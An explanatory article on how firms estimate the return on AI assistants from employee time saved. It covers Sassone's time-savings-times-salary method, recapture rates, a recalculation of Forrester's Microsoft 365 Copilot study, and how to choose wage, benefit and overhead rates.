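# Return on investment from AI time savings: how firms estimate the payoff and where the estimates go wrong

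## How is employee time saved turned into a return on investment?

Return on investment (ROI) is the net gain from a purchase as a percentage of what the purchase cost. Firms calculate it for machinery, training and software, and now for generative AI assistants that draft emails, summarise meetings and search company files. The benefit of a machine that makes more parts per hour is fairly easy to price. An AI assistant in an office mostly saves employees time, which no customer pays for directly. Firms often value that time by estimating how many hours employees save and multiplying by what those employees cost per hour, a method decades older than generative AI.

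### ROI, net present value and payback

The basic formula is

ROI = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs,

over a stated period. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 today for software that brings in $60,000 at the end of each of the next two years. Benefits come to $120,000, the net gain is $20,000, and the ROI is 20%.

That sum treats a dollar in two years' time as equal to a dollar now, but finance departments usually discount later money at a yearly rate. At 10%, a dollar due in one year is worth 1 ÷ 1.10 today, or about 91 cents, and a dollar due in two years is worth 1 ÷ 1.21, or about 83 cents. The discounted value of a future sum is its present value. OpenStax's *Summary* defines net present value (NPV) as the present value of a project's cash inflows minus the present value of its cash outflows, and a firm should accept a project whose NPV is positive. The benefits of the software above have a present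 value of $104,132, so its NPV is $4,132. Dividing that by the cost gives an ROI of 4%, compared with 20% without discounting.

Payback is the time a firm needs to recover its initial outlay, here 20 months if the money arrives evenly through each year. It is the simplest of these measures but, as OpenStax warns, it ignores the time value of money. It also ignores everything after the payback date, so a tool that pays for itself in ten months and then falls out of use can look better than one that takes two years to pay for itself and lasts ten years.

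### From a time saving to a productivity gain

A time saving is the fall in the hours needed to do the same work at the same quality. A productivity gain is the rise in output per hour. People often swap one for the other, but the percentages differ. If *t* is the share of time saved, the same output now takes (1 − *t*) of the old hours, so

productivity gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) − 1.

A clerk who processes 40 insurance claims in a 40-hour week, and needs only 32 hours with a new tool, saves 20% of the time. Output per hour rises from 1 claim to 1.25, a productivity gain of 25%. The two percentages are close when savings are small, since 5% of time saved is a 5.3% productivity gain and 10% is 11.1%. But saving 50% of the time doubles output per hour, a 100% gain. The usual mistake is to treat a productivity gain as a time saving. An analyst who reads that a tool raised output per hour by 25%,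 and enters 25% as the share of hours saved, overstates the saving by a quarter.

A percentage time saving also depends on which hours it is measured against. Someone who spends five hours a week writing emails and cuts that time by 20% saves one hour, which is 2.5% of a 40-hour week. A calculation that uses the whole salary should therefore use 2.5%, not 20%.

### Time savings times salary

In the 1980s, companies were buying computers for managers and professionals, and senior executives had grown wary of claims that the computers would raise productivity. *Cost Benefit Analysis of Information Systems* (Sassone, 1988) surveyed eight ways of justifying such purchases. The most common was to compare the cost of the new system with the costs it would remove, typically the pay of clerks. This method worked for traditional data processing but worked badly for a desktop computer that helped a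 manager without replacing any staff.

For those cases Sassone described an "increasingly popular" alternative, which he called time savings times salary. The analyst estimates the share of workers' time that the system will save and multiplies it by their loaded pay, meaning salary plus fringe benefits and direct overhead. His example was a department of 100 workers who each cost the company $50,000 a year and would each save an average of 10% of their time:

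100 × 10% × $50,000 = $500,000 a year.

The reasoning is that if a firm saves 10% of its workers' time and does not cut its workforce by 10%, the workers must do 10% more work, and that extra work must be worth 10% of what the present work costs. Sassone found this intuitively plausible and easy to apply. He also listed five assumptions behind it about how a firm hires and how its workers spend the time saved.

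Strictly, the extra work would be 11.1%, by the conversion above. If the firm keeps all 100 people and fills their freed time with more of the same work, it produces what about 111 people used to produce. At the old cost per worker, the extra 11.1 workers would have cost about $556,000. The $500,000 is what the firm would save by doing the old amount of work with 90 people. Few analysts would worry about a difference this small.

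A larger problem is that the formula leaves out what workers do with the time they save. Sassone asked whether an hour has the same value if a worker spends it at the water cooler, on a bit more of everything, or on the most important task. It clearly does not, but the formula gives $500,000 in all three cases.

### The recapture rate

Employees may not spend all the time they save on useful work, so later versions of the calculation add a recapture rate, the assumed share of saved time that turns into work of value to the firm. If an employee saves ten hours and spends six of them on useful work, the rate is 60% and the analyst counts six hours.

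The idea was in use well before generative AI, under another name. In *Quantifying Returns from Increased Productivity* (2007), the technology analyst firm Nucleus Research told managers to multiply their estimate of time saved by a "productivity correction factor" between 0 and 1. It suggested 0.7 to 0.9 for sales representatives, who often work on commission, and close to 1 for line workers when everyone on the line saves the same amount of time and a foreman is watching. It suggested 0.5 or less for marketing staff, reasoning that they might use the time to update their résumés. Managers who were unsure could use 0.5. Nucleus Research said the factors came from its work on thousands of technology deployments, but it included no supporting data in the note.

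The choice of correction factor can change the estimate a great deal. *Truth in Productivity*, a worksheet from the technology magazine Baseline, describes a packaged-goods company that expects a knowledge-management system to save 20 marketing employees about four hours each in a 40-hour week. At an average loaded cost of $54,000 per employee, the raw saving is 20 × $54,000 × 10% = $108,000. The worksheet then applies a correction factor of 80% to get "true savings" of $86,400. But its own table of factors lists 50% or less for marketing personnel, which would have given $54,000 at most.

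Forrester, a research and consulting company whose business cases are widely used to sell software, counts 50% of the time saved as productive. Its reason, given in *The Projected Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft Teams With Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), is that not all the time employees reclaim will necessarily go to "value-adding work". That justifies a figure below 100%, but not 50% in particular. Forrester's tables credit other inputs to interviews and surveys but list the 50% as part of its standard method, so the figure doesn't show how employees actually spend the time they save.

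### A modern business case: Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, at a list price of $30 per user per month. Microsoft commissioned a study of it, *The Total Economic Impact of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Forrester, March 2025). Forrester interviewed 16 decision-makers at 12 organisations and surveyed 367 people with experience of the product. It combined their answers into one imaginary firm with 25,000 employees and $6.25 billion in annual revenue. This firm gives Copilot to 3,000 people in the first year, 6,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third.

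Microsoft gave Forrester the names of the customers to interview and commented on the study, but Forrester kept editorial control. Forrester did not compare Copilot's users with similar employees who lacked it, so the study has no measure of what would have happened over the same period without the tool.

Vendors buy these studies to help them sell. Forrester (2022) applied the method to the studies themselves, after interviewing eight customers who had bought one. The imaginary vendor it modeled gained 60% more sales leads in the first six months, converted 2.5% of leads instead of 1%, and earned an ROI of 134%. One of the eight customers, a marketing executive at a cybersecurity company, valued the study because it "provides an ROI and justification for our software". Microsoft has kept commissioning them. The Teams study of July 2025 projected an ROI of between 122% and 408%, and Forrester's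 *The Projected Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft AI Solutions* (2026) applied the format to retailers and consumer-goods companies. Anyone can check the Copilot study's arithmetic, but its returns are calculated for an imaginary firm, so it too is best read as a vendor's illustration.

#### The time line

The largest benefit in the study is time saved. For the first year Forrester builds it from these inputs:

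| Input | Year one | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Users outside sales, marketing and customer service | 2,010 | Imaginary firm |
| Hours saved per user per month | 9 | Interviews and survey |
| Months | 12 | |
| Fully burdened hourly rate | $38 | Imaginary firm |
| Recapture rate | 50% | Forrester's standard |

2,010 × 9 × 12 × $38 × 50% = $4,124,520.

The first three numbers give 217,080 hours saved. At $38 an hour, which covers salary and what the employer pays on top of it, those hours cost the firm $8,249,040, and half of that, $4,124,520, is the benefit.

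Apart from its last factor, Forrester's calculation is Sassone's formula expressed in hours. The $38 hourly rate is a yearly cost of $79,650 divided by 2,080 working hours. Nine hours out of a working month of about 173 hours is a time saving of 5.2%, or a productivity gain of 5.5%. Sassone's formula would multiply 2,010 workers by 5.2% and by roughly $79,000, giving twice Forrester's figure because it omits the last factor.

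The nine-hour figure is based on what people told the consultants. Interviewees said that general users typically saved 8 hours a month and highly sophisticated users up to 20, based on employees' own reports. Survey respondents also gave average savings by task, including 34.2% on creating content, 20.0% on writing emails and 10.9% on planning and delegating. These percentages are higher than 5.2% because each applies to one activity, not the whole month.

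The formula gives 9 × $38 × 50% = $171 a month for each user counted, against a licence price of $30. At the same hourly rate and recapture rate, saving about 1.6 hours a month would cover the licence. The method appeals to sellers of cheap software for well-paid staff because even a modest estimate of time saved exceeds the subscription price, though not necessarily the other costs of introducing the tool.

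Only the number of users changes in years two and three, raising the benefit to $8.2 million and then $13.7 million. Forrester takes 10% off each year's figure for risk and discounts at 10% a year, which leaves a three-year present value of $18.8 million.

The study presents this sum as a fall in the firm's operating expenses, of 0.07% in the first year and 0.24% in the third, and as a matching rise in its profit margin. That label is strange, because Forrester assumes that users spend the recaptured half of their time on other productive tasks, which leaves the wage bill unchanged. To make a cashable saving, one that lowers its spending, the firm would have to pay for fewer hours, hire fewer people or buy in less work. The $4.1 million is an estimate of what the extra work is worth, and it would appear in the firm's accounts only if that work later brought in revenue or replaced some other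 expense.

#### The sales gains and the smaller staff benefits

The second-largest benefit has nothing to do with hours. Forrester assumes that Copilot helps the imaginary firm to sell more, in three ways that grow over time. By the third year they look like this:

- The firm starts with 100,000 qualified sales opportunities a year and gains 2.7% more. It wins 20% of the extra 2,700, which makes 540 new customers at $115,000 each, or $62.1 million in revenue.
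- Its win rate on the original opportunities goes from 20% to 20.5%, worth $57.5 million.
- Revenue from existing customers rises by 1%, worth $39.5 million.

The extra revenue totals $159.1 million. Forrester multiplies this by a net profit margin of 7.8% to get $12.4 million, then subtracts 15% for risk. The present value over three years is $14.8 million.

The evidence for these gains is thin. On win rates, Forrester cites one senior manager at a professional services firm, who estimated an improvement of 1% to 5%. On opportunities, it cites seven people in sales roles, who put the average increase at 18.1%. On customer retention, it gives no figure, only the example of a product manager at a financial company who used Copilot to analyse customer sentiment. Forrester did assume much smaller gains than respondents reported, such as 2.7% instead of 18.1% for opportunities. It was arguably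 cautious about the margin too, since some of a firm's costs stay fixed when it sells a little more, so an extra dollar of revenue often adds more to profit than the average margin implies. But cautious assumptions don't strengthen the evidence for the gains themselves. A rise in the win rate from 20% to 20.5% would be hard for a firm to distinguish from an ordinary good year, and even harder to attribute to Copilot.

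The remaining $3.2 million comes from new employees settling in faster and fewer employees leaving. Survey respondents credited Copilot with cutting staff turnover by 19.8% on average, but Forrester again used a lower figure, assuming a 5% cut by the third year, from 20% of staff leaving each year to 19%.

#### How the total becomes 116%

| Three-year present value | $ million |
|---|---|
| Time saved | 18.8 |
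| Sales gains | 14.8 |
| Faster onboarding and lower turnover | 3.2 |
| All benefits | 36.8 |
| All costs | 17.1 |
| Net present value | 19.7 |

The costs cover licences, set-up and staff training. Dividing the net present value of $19.7 million by the costs of $17.1 million gives an ROI of 116%, based on the unrounded figures. The ten-month payback period is calculated from the first year alone. The firm spends $1.87 million before it starts and makes a net gain of $2.37 million over the next twelve months, so if the gain arrives evenly, it recovers its initial spending after nine and a half months.

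### Recomputing the return

Forrester publishes every line of its calculation, so a reader can change one assumption at a time. Removing the sales gains cuts the benefits to $22.0 million and the ROI from 116% to about 29%. Keeping the sales gains but halving the recapture rate for saved time, from 50% to 25%, cuts the ROI to about 60%.

The 29% is somewhat too low because Forrester left the hours saved by sales, marketing and customer service staff out of its time savings. These staff make up a third of the users: 990 of the 3,000 in the first year and 3,300 of the 10,000 in the third. Forrester wanted to avoid counting the same benefit twice, as time saved and as higher sales, a sound precaution that Nucleus Research had urged on managers in 2007. But the costs cover every user, so anyone who removes the sales gains still counts the cost of licences and training for those 3,300 people without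 counting any of the time they save.

A fairer estimate replaces the sales gains with the value of these employees' saved time. If they also save nine hours a month, valued at $38 an hour, the total value of time saved rises to $28.1 million and the ROI is about 83%. At a 25% recapture rate, the investment roughly breaks even.

| Version of the calculation | Benefits ($ million) | ROI |
|---|---|---|
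| As published | 36.8 | 116% |
| Recapture rate on the time line at 25% | 27.4 | 60% |
| No sales gains | 22.0 | 29% |
| No sales gains, all users' hours counted | 31.2 | 83% |
| The same, recapture rate on the time line at 25% | 17.2 | 1% |

The costs are $17.1 million in every row. The rows differ only in their assumptions about whether Copilot brings in sales and how much of the saved time becomes useful work, neither of which the study measured.

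Forrester's earlier estimates for the same product covered an even wider range. Forrester (2024), a projection made for Microsoft about five months after Copilot's release, modeled an imaginary firm of the same size with the same rollout. The consultants interviewed eight people with early experience of the tool and surveyed 351 others whose companies were only considering something like it. They estimated three-year benefits of $36.0 million in a low case, $64.6 million in a middle case and $94.4 million in a high case, against costs of $17.0 million in each, for an ROI of roughly 112%, 281% or 457%. A year later, when they could survey people who had used the product, they estimated benefits of $36.8 million, barely above the earlier low case.

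Forrester makes no assumption about the return that other organisations will get, and advises readers to put their own estimates into the framework. One way to do this is breakeven analysis, an old method that Sassone listed among his eight. Readers work out how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to cover the costs, then judge whether that is believable. With every user's hours counted and no sales gains, the imaginary firm breaks even if each user saves about four and a half hours a month at a recapture rate of 50%, or about nine hours at 25%. Either way, each user has to put a little over two extra hours a month into work that is worth at least $38 an hour to the firm.

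## When is an hour saved worth an hour's pay?

Forrester's $38 is what an hour of an employee's time costs the firm. The time-savings-times-salary method assumes that a saved hour is also worth that much. The economic argument for this is that a firm that hires sensibly keeps adding hours of work until the last one brings in only as much as it costs, so an extra hour freed by software should be worth roughly the wage plus burden.

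### Hiring until the last hour pays for itself

Economists call the value of the extra output from one more hour of work its marginal product. It usually falls as a firm hires more people, because the firm takes on the most profitable work first. Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays $40 an hour for each bookkeeper, $30 in wages and $10 in burden. After the firm's other expenses, the eleventh bookkeeper adds $46 an hour and the twelfth adds $40. A thirteenth would add $35, so the firm stops at twelve. If software then saves one of them an hour, the firm can put that hour into the next-best work, worth between $35 and $40.

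The more time the software saves, the more an hour's pay overstates the average value of a saved hour. Suppose the software frees a quarter of the time of twelve bookkeepers paid $40 an hour. That is equivalent to adding three bookkeepers, who would have added $35, $30 and $25 an hour. Unless the software also speeds up the new work, the freed hours are worth an average of $30 each, and valuing them at $40 overstates their worth by a third.

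Transport planners have used the same reasoning since the 1960s to estimate how much employers gain when a new road or railway shortens business trips. According to Transport for NSW's *Working while travelling* (New South Wales, Australia), firms in a competitive labour market hire until the value of an extra hour's work equals the wage plus "on costs" (burden), so an hour moved from travelling to working is worth what the employer pays for it. *How Should Business Travel Time Savings be Valued?* (Wardman, Batley and colleagues, 2015) found that 14 of the 16 countries and organisations with official guidance used this approach, but concluded that it was not a suitable basis for valuing business travel time.

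### The five assumptions

Sassone named five conditions that a firm must meet for the method to hold.

1. Management allocates its resources efficiently. If it doesn't, some staff already spend their time on work worth less than it costs, and a saved hour may go the same way. A department whose reports are worth $10 for each $40 hour may simply write more of them.
2. No budget limit holds back hiring. If a hiring freeze had stopped the bookkeeping firm at ten people, the next hour would have been worth about $46, and the method would understate it.
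3. The firm employs the right number of each kind of worker. If it had hired fourteen bookkeepers, the next hour would be worth less than $30, and the method would overstate it. The mix matters too, since a firm with too few secretaries leaves its managers to do the filing.
4. Work comparable in value to the present work remains to be done. Without it, the saved hour is worth little or nothing, however well the firm has hired.
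5. Workers spread the saved time over their tasks by a fixed formula. Sassone saw no reason to expect this, because the formula describes neither how people behave nor how they ought to. If more of the time goes to their best work, the method understates its value, and if more of it is wasted, the method overstates it.

A large employer in a small labour market can value an hour of work above the wage it pays, even if it is well run and has no hiring limit. Suppose it has ten employees at $40 an hour and can attract an eleventh only by paying everyone $41. The extra hour costs it $51, made up of $41 for the new employee and $1 more for each of the other ten, so it leaves undone any work worth less than $51. Software that frees an hour lets it do some of that work. Wardman and colleagues doubted that this matters much for well-paid business travellers, who can change jobs if an employer underpays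 them. The same is probably true of many professionals whose firms give them AI assistants.

### One saved hour, three outcomes

Suppose an AI tool saves the bookkeeping firm one hour. The firm can use that hour to spend less or sell more, or it may gain nothing from it.

#### The firm spends less

If the firm also uses a contractor at $55 an hour, it can have the bookkeeper spend the freed hour on the contractor's work and save $55. If it cuts the bookkeeper's paid hours instead, it saves $33: the $30 wage and $3 of payroll taxes, which vary with hours, but not the $7 of health insurance, which doesn't. To save the full $40, it would have to eliminate a whole job, which is hard when the saved hours are spread across many people.

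Sassone called this method cost displacement or avoidance. It also covers future spending, such as the pay of a thirteenth bookkeeper whom a growing firm no longer has to hire. He considered it easy to audit because it needs only estimates of costs. In his example, a system costs $100,000 a year and clerks cost $20,000 each, so the system must displace five clerks to break even. A firm that expects to displace only one to three shouldn't buy it on those grounds.

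#### The firm sells more

Suppose instead that the firm has been turning clients away because it cannot find another bookkeeper. The bookkeeper can use the freed hour to prepare one simple tax return, which sells for $120 and adds $20 in filing fees and other direct expenses, leaving a contribution margin of $100. The bookkeeper's pay isn't subtracted because the firm was already paying it. A 2006 table of technology benefits in the Journal of Accountancy treats extra delivery trips the same way, as additional sales minus direct variable costs.

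The saved hour is worth $100, two and a half times its $40 cost, only because the firm could not hire. If it could have hired a bookkeeper at $40 an hour and earned the same $100, the AI tool saved it only the $40, because the other $60 was available without the tool. An analyst who credits the tool with the whole margin therefore needs evidence that something other than a lack of effort was limiting sales, and that the tool removed that limit.

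Customers also have to want the extra work. Suppose the firm prepares 1,000 of these returns a year at $120 each. To sell 50 more, it must lower the price to $118 for everyone, and to sell 100 more, it must lower it to $115. The first 50 extra returns raise revenue by $3,900 and direct expenses by $1,000, so each freed hour brings in $58. The next 50 raise revenue by only $2,600 and direct expenses by another $1,000, so each hour brings in $32. The firm still makes $95 on each return after direct expenses, but most of the gain from the second 50 goes to existing clients through the lower price.

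Sales gains are also hard to check. Sassone pointed out that a forecast of a 10% rise in revenue can be untestable even in retrospect, because whatever the firm earns, someone can say it would otherwise have earned less. The firm can test the forecast only if it has a good estimate of what revenue would have been without the tool, such as one based on results from similar staff who don't use it.

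#### The firm gains nothing

In the third case, the firm won't gain any more clients, uses no contractors and keeps its staff on the same hours. The bookkeeper finishes earlier and tidies old files or goes for a walk. Revenue and other spending don't change, so the saved hour is worth $0 to the firm, which still has to pay for the software. The bookkeeper may well be better off. A government deciding whether to build a railway would count that kind of benefit, but it doesn't belong in the firm's ROI unless it also helps the firm financially, for example by reducing staff turnover.

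| What happens to the saved hour | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Replaces an hour of a contractor's time | $55 |
| Comes off the bookkeeper's paid hours | $33 |
| Produces an extra sale, when the firm could not have hired | $100 |
| Produces an extra sale, when the firm could have hired | $40 |
| Leads to no useful work | $0 |

Multiplying time saved by salary values an hour at $40 in every row of the table. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that working time fell by an average of 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. For one bookkeeper, the standard method would value that time at $61 a week, but based on the table it could be worth anywhere from nothing to $152.

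### Does the method overstate or understate?

Sassone thought that in practice the method tended to underestimate the value of office systems, "sometimes by a wide margin", because a worker may be worth more to the firm than he or she costs, and because a good system lets people spend more time on their most important work. His survey contains no measurements to back this claim. Electronic Data Systems, a computer-services company, partly supported the work.

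Later consultants made the opposite correction. The factors that Nucleus Research, Baseline and Forrester apply to saved time never exceed 100%, so they can lower an estimate but not raise it. This rules out Sassone's view in advance, though it will seem reasonable to anyone who thinks business cases for AI are inflated.

The disagreement is mainly about the fifth assumption, which concerns where the saved time goes. Sassone expected firms to direct it towards better work, while the later consultants expected some of it to be lost. Both can happen in the same office. The value of a saved hour is the share that goes into useful work multiplied by what an hour of that work is worth. If a bookkeeper paid $40 an hour wastes half of each saved hour and spends the other half on work worth $80 an hour, the saved hour is worth $40, so the plain method is right by coincidence. Applying a 50% recapture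 rate would give $20, half the true value, unless the analyst also raised the hourly value. If there is no worthwhile work left to do, the fourth assumption also fails, and the sceptics are right however the workers use their time.

Transport economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, and their answer is usually lower than the wage. The Hensher equation, named after the economist David Hensher, separates the uses of a saved hour of travel. Leaving aside any gain from less tired staff, the employer's part is

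value to the employer = (1 − *r* − *pq*) × marginal product.

Here *r* is the share of the saved time that the employee takes as leisure, *p* is the share that the employee would have spent working on the train or plane, and *q* is how productive that work is compared with work at the office. Suppose an hour of office work is worth $40, the employee takes a quarter of the saved time as leisure, and the employee would have worked for 40% of it while traveling, at 90% of normal productivity. The employer gains (1 − 0.25 − 0.36) × $40, or $15.60, for each hour saved. The full equation also adds the employee's own benefit.

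The *pq* term covers work done while travelling and has no obvious counterpart in office software, but the *r* term, the share of saved time taken as leisure, applies directly. If an employee takes a quarter of the saved time as leisure, an hour valued at $40 is worth $30 to the employer. Wardman and colleagues expected the equation to give lower values than the wage-based approach, "possibly considerably so", but some of the evidence they reviewed showed only a small gap. Sweden's version gave a value for rail only 15% lower, and an early comparison by Fowkes and colleagues in 1986 found little difference between the methods. Wardman and colleagues also noted that the equation can miss gains to the employer, such as more time with clients, and that employers may eventually recover some of the leisure time by changing contracts.

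### The work value model

Sassone's own remedy was to stop giving every hour of a person's time the same value. *Office Information Systems Cost Justification* (Sassone and Schwartz, 1986) presented this idea for engineering offices as the hedonic wage model. In economics, a hedonic method splits a price into the parts that make it up, for example to estimate how much an extra bedroom adds to the price of a house. Here the price is a worker's pay, and the parts are the kinds of work the worker does. Sassone's 1988 survey calls the same model the work value model.

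It starts with a table of who does what. Sassone's example has three levels of staff:

| | Managerial work | Professional work | Clerical work | Non-productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Professionals | – | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Secretaries | – | – | 80% | 20% |

Managerial work includes planning, budgeting and personnel matters, and professional work includes analysis and technical reports. Clerical work is filing, copying and retyping. Non-productive time includes travel, waiting and searching for information.

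The next step applies the hiring argument to each row. If a firm hires managers until the last one is just worth the cost, then what a manager costs per hour must equal the value of the mix of work that a manager does in an hour. Sassone's survey gives no pay figures, so suppose that secretaries cost $24 an hour, professionals $48 and managers $78. Let *C*, *P* and *M* be the values of an hour of clerical, professional and managerial work, and count non-productive time as zero:

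- Secretaries: 0.8*C* = 24, so *C* = $30.
- Professionals: 0.7*P* + 0.2 × 30 = 48, so *P* = $60.
- Managers: 0.5*M* + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 78, so *M* = $120.

An hour of managerial work is worth much more than an hour of a manager's pay because managers spend only half their time on it. Suppose an AI assistant takes over half of each manager's clerical work, saving four hours in a 40-hour week, and the managers spend those hours managing. Clerical work falls from 20% to 10% of their time, and managerial work rises from 50% to 60%. The gain is 4 × $120 = $480 a week for each manager, compared with 4 × $78 = $312 by the standard method. If the assistant's clerical work is useless, the firm loses the $120 of clerical output those four hours used to produce, and the gain falls to $360.

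Other uses of the same four hours give very different results:

| Use of the four hours | Weekly value |
|---|---|
| Managerial work | $480 |
| All activities, in the same proportions as before | $312 |
| Professional work | $240 |
| More clerical work | $120 |
| Non-productive time | $0 |

The second row matches the standard method exactly, so in this example the fifth assumption's fixed formula is equivalent to assuming that managers use the saved time to do a little more of everything, including wasting time. They would also match the $312 if they wasted 35% of the saved time and spent the other 65% managing.

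The model removes the fifth assumption but still relies on the ones about efficient hiring, which fit awkwardly with the table. At these rates, a firm can hire a secretary to do clerical work for $30 an hour, so it is odd for an efficient firm to have people who could be doing work worth $120 an hour spend a fifth of their week on filing and copying. The tasks may be too scattered to hand over, in which case software that does them on the spot is valuable. Or the firm may have hired badly, in which case its pay bill is a poor guide to what managerial work is worth. This method also puts a higher value on managers' work if the firm overpays them. And since *M* is the value of the next hour of managing, applying it to a large number of extra hours would be risky.

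Cilek, Janko and colleagues (2004), in *A hedonic wage model‐based methodology for evaluating the benefits of IT investments*, later applied the approach to IT systems for prison administration, because only a small percentage of the benefits of such systems comes as cost savings. Prisons also have no extra sales to count, so valuing better use of staff time is one of the few ways left to estimate the benefits.

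The main practical obstacle is collecting the data. The firm needs the hourly cost of each level of staff and a reliable record of how each level spends its time. A realistic table is also much bigger than the one in the example. Sassone lists nine possible job levels, each with a matching type of work, which makes nine rows and ten columns with non-productive time included. Small errors matter too. If managers in the example really spend 40% of their time managing and waste 20%, the same equation gives *M* = $150 instead of $120, and the value of the four hours rises from $480 to $600. Sassone warned that surveys or time logs could be slow and expensive, and that the model was hard to explain quickly in a management briefing. But the firm can check its forecast by recording everyone's time again once the system is in use.

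## Which salary and burden rate should the estimate use?

The time-savings-times-salary method values a saved hour at what the employee costs, and analysts disagree about what that cost should include. For an employee who earns $80,000 a year and saves 5% of their working time, common choices give a yearly benefit of $4,000 to $8,000.

### What employers pay on top of wages

Private employers in the US spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). Wages and salaries accounted for $32.82 of this and benefits for $14.07. Dividing the total by wages gives the multiplier that turns a wage into a cost:

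$46.89 ÷ $32.82 = 1.43.

The burden rate, before any overhead, is therefore 43% of wages. Analysts can easily get this wrong because the official release reports benefits as 30% of total compensation. Adding 30% to the average wage gives $42.67 an hour, which is 9% too low.

The March 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) breaks the benefits down:

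| Benefit | Cost per hour worked | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Paid leave (vacation, holidays, sick and personal leave) | $3.54 | 10.9% |
| Supplemental pay (overtime, shift premiums, some bonuses) | $1.90 | 5.8% |
| Insurance, mostly health | $3.62 | 11.1% |
| Retirement and savings plans | $1.57 | 4.8% |
| Legally required benefits | $3.38 | 10.4% |
| All benefits | $14.01 | 43.0% |

Most of the cost of legally required benefits is the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which is $2.78. The rest pays for unemployment insurance and for workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. The bureau will drop workers' compensation from the series starting with the December 2026 data. Employers will still have to pay for workers' compensation, but leaving it out would lower the multiplier from 1.43 to 1.42 on the March figures.

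The multiplier has been steady. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for December 2025 ($46.15 in total, $32.36 in wages) also give 1.43. But it varies between groups of workers. In June 2026 it was 1.46 for full-time employees in private industry, 1.25 for part-time employees and 1.63 in state and local government. The averages also include people who get no health insurance or pension from their employer. A firm that knows its own payroll costs should use them instead of the averages.

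### Paid leave and the hours in a year

The 1.43 multiplier applies to an hourly wage, and many business cases misapply it to an annual salary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves vacations and other leave out of hours worked, and counts the pay for that leave as a benefit. An annual salary already includes it. Multiplying $80,000 by 1.43 therefore counts the leave twice and gives $114,400. The correct multiplier for a salary moves paid leave from benefits to pay:

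$46.60 ÷ ($32.60 + $3.54) = 1.29.

On this basis the employee costs about $103,200 a year.

The analyst then has to choose how many hours to divide by to get an hourly rate. A year of 52 forty-hour weeks has 2,080 paid hours, but after holidays, vacations and sick days an employee might work about 1,800. Dividing by 2,080 gives $49.62 an hour, and dividing by 1,800 gives $57.33, which is 16% more. The higher figure is the cost of an hour at work, because the employer pays for all 2,080 hours and gets only 1,800 of them. For a typical American, 1,800 is probably a little low. Paid leave costs employers $4.40 per hour worked for full-time staff whose wages average $36.97. If employers pay leave at the normal rate, someone with 2,080 paid hours works about 1,860.

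Using paid hours or hours worked gives the same value for a percentage time saving, as long as the analyst uses the same basis for the hours saved and the hourly rate. Five percent of 2,080 paid hours is 104 hours, worth $5,160 at $49.62 each, and 5% of 1,800 hours worked is 90 hours, worth $5,160 at $57.33. Mixing the two causes errors. Suppose an employee saves two hours in each of 45 working weeks. Valuing those 90 hours at $49.62 gives about $4,470, which is too low. Multiplying two hours by 52 weeks and using $57.33 gives about $5,960, which is too high because it counts savings in weeks the employee doesn't work.

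### How much to add for overhead

Some fully burdened rates also include overhead, meaning office space, equipment, training and human resources staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't measure these costs. Two other US agencies have default figures for overhead, because they have to estimate the cost to employers when a new regulation requires staff to fill in forms or attend training.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds 20% for overhead to wages plus benefits when an analyst has no figure for the industry or occupation. With benefits at 43% of wages, the full multiplier is 1.43 × 1.20 = 1.72. EPA's *Handbook on Valuing Changes in Time Use Induced by Regulatory Requirements* (2020) uses the hiring argument to justify including overhead, because the cost of labor includes whatever the worker needs to be productive. The 20% figure is less well supported, since it comes from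 five earlier EPA analyses that EPA chose because they were easy to find and doesn't consider representative. Their overhead rates ranged from 11% to 34%, with a mean of 23% and a median of 17%. Some of the rates EPA uses are also old. A 2019 analysis of paint removers took its 17% rate from earlier EPA work that drew on a 1989 study for chemical manufacturers.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a simpler default and doubles the wage. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) applies this to lawyers, whose median wage is $74.58 an hour, and gets a cost of $149.16. The added 100% covers benefits and overhead. If benefits equal 43% of wages, overhead is the remaining 57%, which equals 40% of wages plus benefits. HHS therefore allows about twice as much for overhead as EPA does.

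HHS commissioned a study of whether it could improve on doubling wages. Baxter, Robinson and Hammitt (2017), in *Valuing Time in U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, argued for including overhead because an employee who fills in a government form uses an office, a phone and a computer that would otherwise support other work. But they found too little data to recommend a better figure than 100%. Companies keep their overhead rates private, and the available rates vary widely. Three offices of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had rates of 33%, 61% and 151% in the same year, even though one accounting firm calculated all three by the same method. Labor Department figures for 16 occupations implied rates from 15% for family doctors to 195% for mail clerks.

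The rates also depend on what they are a percentage of. Baxter and colleagues cite a Justice Department division whose overhead, including benefits, was at least 190% of wages. When benefits were counted in the base instead, overhead was between 77% and 82% of wages plus benefits. An analyst who added 43% for benefits and then 190% for overhead would count the benefits twice. EPA warns that sources use "overhead", "indirect" and "loaded" inconsistently, so it helps to check what a rate covers before applying it.

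### Does overhead fall when an employee saves an hour?

An avoidable cost is one that the firm stops paying as a result of a decision. Rent and equipment aren't avoidable when an AI tool saves someone an hour, because the firm still has the same lease and laptop. EPA acknowledges that its own method includes some costs, such as office space and health insurance, that depend on how many people a firm employs and not on how long they work. If only hours change, these costs should in principle come out of the estimate, but the agency hasn't worked out how to remove them with the data it has.

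Overhead belongs in the estimate if the firm ends up with fewer people or less space. Suppose 100 employees on $80,000 each save 5% of their time, and the firm leaves the next five vacancies unfilled. It avoids 5 × $103,200 = $516,000 a year in salaries and benefits. EPA's 20% would add another $103,200 for overhead, but the firm saves that money only if it gives up the space and equipment that five people used. It might save on laptops within months, but on rent only when the lease ends.

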